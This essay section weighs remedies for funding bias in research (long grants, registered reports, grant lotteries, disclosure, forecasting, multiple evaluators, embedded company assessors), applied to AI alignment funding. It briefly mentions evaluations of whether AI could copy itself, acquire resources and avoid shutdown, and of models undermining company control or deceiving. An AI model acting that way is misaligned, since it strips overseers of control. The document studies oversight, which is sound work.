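Funders, journals and AI companies can try to protect researchers' judgment without first measuring how much money distorts it. Congress tried one remedy in 1974 when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the people who built reactors no longer controlled safety research. Other remedies change how long a grant lasts, when a journal agrees to publish, or what researchers must reveal about their income. Researchers have tested several of these remedies in medicine, psychology and pollution control. They usually measured what people published or advised, so the results are more useful for judging whether people say what suits their funders than whether they convince themselves it is true.

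### Long grants to people

Most grants pay for a project the applicant described in advance, but a funder can instead choose a scientist and let them choose the project. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed biomedical researchers for five years at a time, tolerated early failures, and phased out support for those it didn't renew. A scientist with such a grant can abandon a failing method without risking the next year's salary. That should give scientists less reason to make strategic statements or choose problems strategically. It may also reduce self-persuasion, because they spend less time arguing for one method.

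*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on ordinary NIH grants. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, it estimated that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any of their work from before the appointment. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to succeed, those people should have had fewer flops, so the investigators were probably taking more risks. But they also received more money and prestige, and the study did not test whether they had become more candid about their chances.

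Long grants can make selection bias worse. A funder that prefers hopeful people will support them for five years or more, and the people it turned down may have left by the time it chooses again. In addition, the Hughes investigators were already outstanding, so the results may not apply to newcomers with no track record.

In alignment, students have had the most access to this kind of support. The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowships, for example, can last five years, while many independent researchers live on grants of a year or less. A five-year grant might have kept Wentworth's imaginary Alice working on the harder problem, though it might also have funded her for years without progress.

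### Registered reports

In a registered report, researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis to a journal before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers then have much less reason to exaggerate a finding or leave a failed test unpublished, and they can't switch to a more flattering analysis after seeing the data.

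Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone doubted them, but the figure was still only 50% for the 30 that tested something new. Researchers may also choose this format when they expect a negative result, so the gap probably overstates the format's effect.

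Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar drop in 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Standard treatment had improved in the meantime, making it harder to show that a new treatment was better, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

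Researchers have to wait for reviewers before they can start, which is a serious problem when the model they want to study may be obsolete in six months. The format also favours questions that one experiment can answer, so it could influence which problems researchers choose. It does not address who enters the field.

Machine learning researchers tried reviewing study plans before the results were known, in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, but no alignment venue seems to offer this regularly. A public register of safety tests, like those for drug trials, would be simpler.

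### Grant lotteries

A funder can reject the weak applications and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this for some small exploratory grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation does it to break ties. Once applicants are good enough for the draw, promising more doesn't improve their chances. The draw also reduces the effect of reviewers' preferences. In the earlier worked example, a funder whose scores had a correlation of 0.3 with optimism funded the top quarter of applicants, whose average belief was about 6 points too high. If the funder instead drew lots among the top half and funded half of them, it would support as many people and the error would fall to about 4 points.

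The best argument for lotteries is that reviewers often can't tell middle-ranked applications apart. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) used panel members' individual scores for 2,705 Australian medical applications to simulate what would have happened with different members. About 9% of applications always won funding, 61% never did, and the result for the other 29% depended on which members were on the panel.

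Nobody seems to have tested whether applicants facing a lottery make more modest claims. Liu and colleagues (2020) asked applicants for the New Zealand grants whether a lottery was acceptable, and 63% of the roughly 126 who replied said yes. Support was higher among people who had won.

If reviewers have some ability to tell which proposals are better, a lottery wastes part of that knowledge, although a funder can pay for the few outstanding proposals directly. Lotteries also can't reach people who never apply because they think alignment is hopeless.

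No AI safety funder appears to have awarded research grants by lottery. Effective altruists have run "donor lotteries" since 2016, but the winner of those decides where a pool of donations goes. A grant lottery would also make it easier to study how grants affect applicants' beliefs, because chance alone would decide who won. With 100 winners and 100 losers, a study could probably detect an effect as small as 5 points on the 100-point scale.

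### Disclosing who pays

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the most common. If readers know who funded a claim, they can give it less weight. This should limit the damage from strategic statements, but it doesn't change what the researcher believes.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed how disclosing a financial interest can backfire. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave each of them a suggestion. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

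Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. These guessers earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues thought that some advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount, while others felt that a warning had freed them from the duty to be fair. The researchers' later experiments supported both explanations.

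These advisers were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, and they could not refuse the payment. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often. This suggests that disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict.

Readers also discount industry-funded research indiscriminately. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had, and they marked down rigorous trials as readily as poor ones. Expert reviewers may not discount such research at all. In a randomised trial covering roughly 1,500 manuscripts at a medical journal, telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no detectable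 difference to their ratings (John and colleagues, 2019).

Alignment organisations have been fairly open about their ties. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to the sister of one of them. But a reader could hardly have known how much these ties should lower their confidence that the grant was a good idea.

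### Forecasts and adversarial collaborations

A forecast that a method has a 70% chance of passing a named test by June is easier to check than a claim that the method is promising. If a researcher makes many such forecasts, an outsider can calculate whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This makes it riskier for researchers to say things they don't believe to win funding, and it may also make them less likely to persuade themselves, by showing them their own misses. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

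The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly experts on the subject, spent eight weeks reading and arguing with 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

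The organisers also looked for a question that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups' views closer together. The best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Yet when participants considered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%, so much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon such outcomes might happen.

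Most of the sceptics were generalists with no career in AI to protect, and two months of evidence barely moved them either. That should make anyone cautious about explaining disagreement over AI by funding. (The institute's own money came largely from Open Philanthropy, which had reason to want the disagreement understood, though no obvious reason to want either side to win.)

A good forecasting record also helps less than one would hope. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. But when the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

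Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in public in early 2022. Christiano gave the gold medal about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by about two to one, because he gave the event about twice the probability. That is a modest update from one surprising event, and it concerns the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of alignment.

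These exercises take many hours of skilled people's time. They can also steer researchers toward claims that can be checked, such as those about next year's models, and away from claims about superintelligence. Nobody has yet run an adversarial collaboration on whether alignment is tractable, though it would be easy enough to start one on the more immediate question of how often a blind team will find flaws that others have planted in a model.

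### Several evaluators for each grant

If a fund relies on one grantmaker, its grants reflect that person's opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of the money Jaan Tallinn gives to AI safety, asks about six people to evaluate applications separately. Each estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, and software calculates the grants from those estimates. The fund deliberately favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

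That last choice matters for selection. Suppose each evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with applicants' optimism and 0.1 with the other evaluators' scores. Averaging five evaluators' scores cancels much of the noise but not their shared preference for optimists, so the correlation with optimism rises to 0.57 and the error in the worked example rises from about 6 points to about 11. If each evaluator instead spends a fifth of the budget independently, the error stays at about 6, or shrinks if one of them favors pessimists. A committee that votes could therefore produce more error than a single grantmaker.

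Lightcone Commons, a platform from the group that runs LessWrong, opens a similar process to any donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants have already used its software to distribute more than $100 million. Donors can read every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money, and can then delegate some or all of their giving to evaluators they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving that round. If one is giving $30 million and the other $10 million, the first pays $300,000 of a $400,000 grant and the second pays $100,000.

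Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, and evaluators receive 2% of the grants they attract, so an evaluator who attracts $10 million earns $200,000. This is a sensible way to get good people to do tedious work, but it gives evaluators the same incentive as grant applicants, because an evaluator who concludes that nothing in alignment is worth funding earns nothing.

Applicants may find it harder to flatter five evaluators than one. Lightcone Commons complains that people now apply to dozens of funders and rework the pitch for each. If many donors read a single application, applicants would at least have only one version to defend. Nobody has published a test of whether this process changes what applicants claim or funds researchers with a wider range of beliefs than one grantmaker would.

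### Assessors inside the companies

None of these remedies addresses evidence that a company keeps private. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

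Anthropic's main arrangement, announced on 15 October, is with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories the two agreed on beforehand, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

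OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, from early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of the report and will list the requests that OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

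Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

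That rule would have kept out testimony like the Oak Ridge engineer's about colleagues who doubted the reactor standards. If half of OpenAI's alignment researchers privately thought its methods would fail on stronger models, Apollo would have trouble establishing this except by asking them. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers wouldn't know what it was.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

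#### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies it with computing power, devices and desks. METR has long relied on donations rather than fees from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic directly pays its other main assessor, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In its announcement, Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better but says that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, a standard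 that is hard to reconcile with the Accenture contract.

There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

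The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the pooled fee. The rechecks may have mattered most, and they worked because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. Assessors could recheck tests of today's models in the same way, but not judgments about superintelligence.

Refusing payment also doesn't guarantee independence. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were biased towards their client even on a flat fee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to the company, and involved only as long as Anthropic wants it. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to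 step aside.

#### What the assessors have reported

METR's record suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, before the current arrangement, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's argument inadequate, which is hard to explain by a wish to please the company. It also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

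The first big report after METR moved in was less open. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. This may well have been justified, since it could be dangerous for competitors to learn how to do AI research faster. METR had the right to tell readers how much was missing.

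The report nevertheless revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than its writers were, though it wasn't false, and an outsider with access could point this out.

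Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read a report and reach their own view, because otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Outsiders also have different incentives, since they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. After the redactions in October, readers had to rely on METR's judgment for the most important points.

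All of this concerns what today's models do and how companies handle them. An assessor can stop a company from overstating its success with current methods, which removes one source of false confidence about alignment. A confidential survey would be needed to learn what the company's researchers believe about the rest of the problem, and none of the announced assessments includes one.

### Would more money from more sources help?

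More money should weaken selection by funders, at least for a while. In the worked example, if a funder's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with applicants' optimism, funding three quarters of applicants instead of one quarter would reduce the error from about 6 points to about 2. Applicants with a good chance of funding also have less reason to exaggerate.

However, fields grow to absorb their budgets. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired more scientists and built laboratories. The budget then levelled off, and the share of applications funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Promotional language in applications kept increasing throughout. The same could happen in alignment if a few years of generous donations pay to train thousands of new researchers and a fall in AI share prices then leaves them competing for less money.

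Having more donors protects against such a fall only if their fortunes don't move together. Suppose ten donors give the same amount on average, and each one's giving typically varies by 50% from year to year. If their giving varies independently, the total varies by about 16%. If their giving has a correlation of 0.8, as it might when everyone's wealth is in AI companies, the total varies by about 45%, and adding a thousand similar donors would barely change that.

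These donors' opinions may vary more than their investments. An Anthropic engineer who thinks alignment is nearly solved and a colleague who thinks the company should stop can hold the same stock and fund very different people. If one rejects a researcher, the researcher can go to the other, which was hardly possible when one foundation paid for most independent work. But all these donors chose to work at an AI company or invest in one, so people who think nobody should build such systems will be rare among them.

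Donors could remove part of the problem by selling their AI shares. A foundation that moved the money into a broad index fund would still have income if alignment turned out to be hopeless and the labs had to stop, though it would give up the gains if AI companies kept growing. Government money would help more, provided it didn't come from the AI companies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could fund and protect outside evaluators, so one of the companies under assessment is helping to design that remedy too.

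The table gives the likely effect of each remedy on the four routes. Most entries are inferences, because almost no trial has measured researchers' private beliefs.

| Remedy | Strategic statement | Self-persuasion | Selection | Problem choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long grants to people | May reduce | May reduce | May worsen | May reduce |
| Registered reports | Reduce in published results | May reduce | Little effect | May worsen |
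| Grant lotteries | May reduce | Little effect | Reduce if reviewers favour optimists; no effect on who applies | May reduce |
| Disclosure | Can reduce or worsen | Little effect | May reduce, if people can decline the conflict | Little effect |
| Forecasts and adversarial collaborations | May reduce | May reduce slightly | Little effect | May worsen |
| Several evaluators, each with a budget | May reduce | Little effect | May reduce, if their tastes differ | May reduce |
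| Several evaluators who average scores | May reduce | Little effect | May worsen | Little effect |
| Assessors inside companies | Reduce in company statements | Little effect | Little effect | May reduce slightly |
| More money from more sources | May reduce | Little effect | May reduce while money is plentiful | May reduce |
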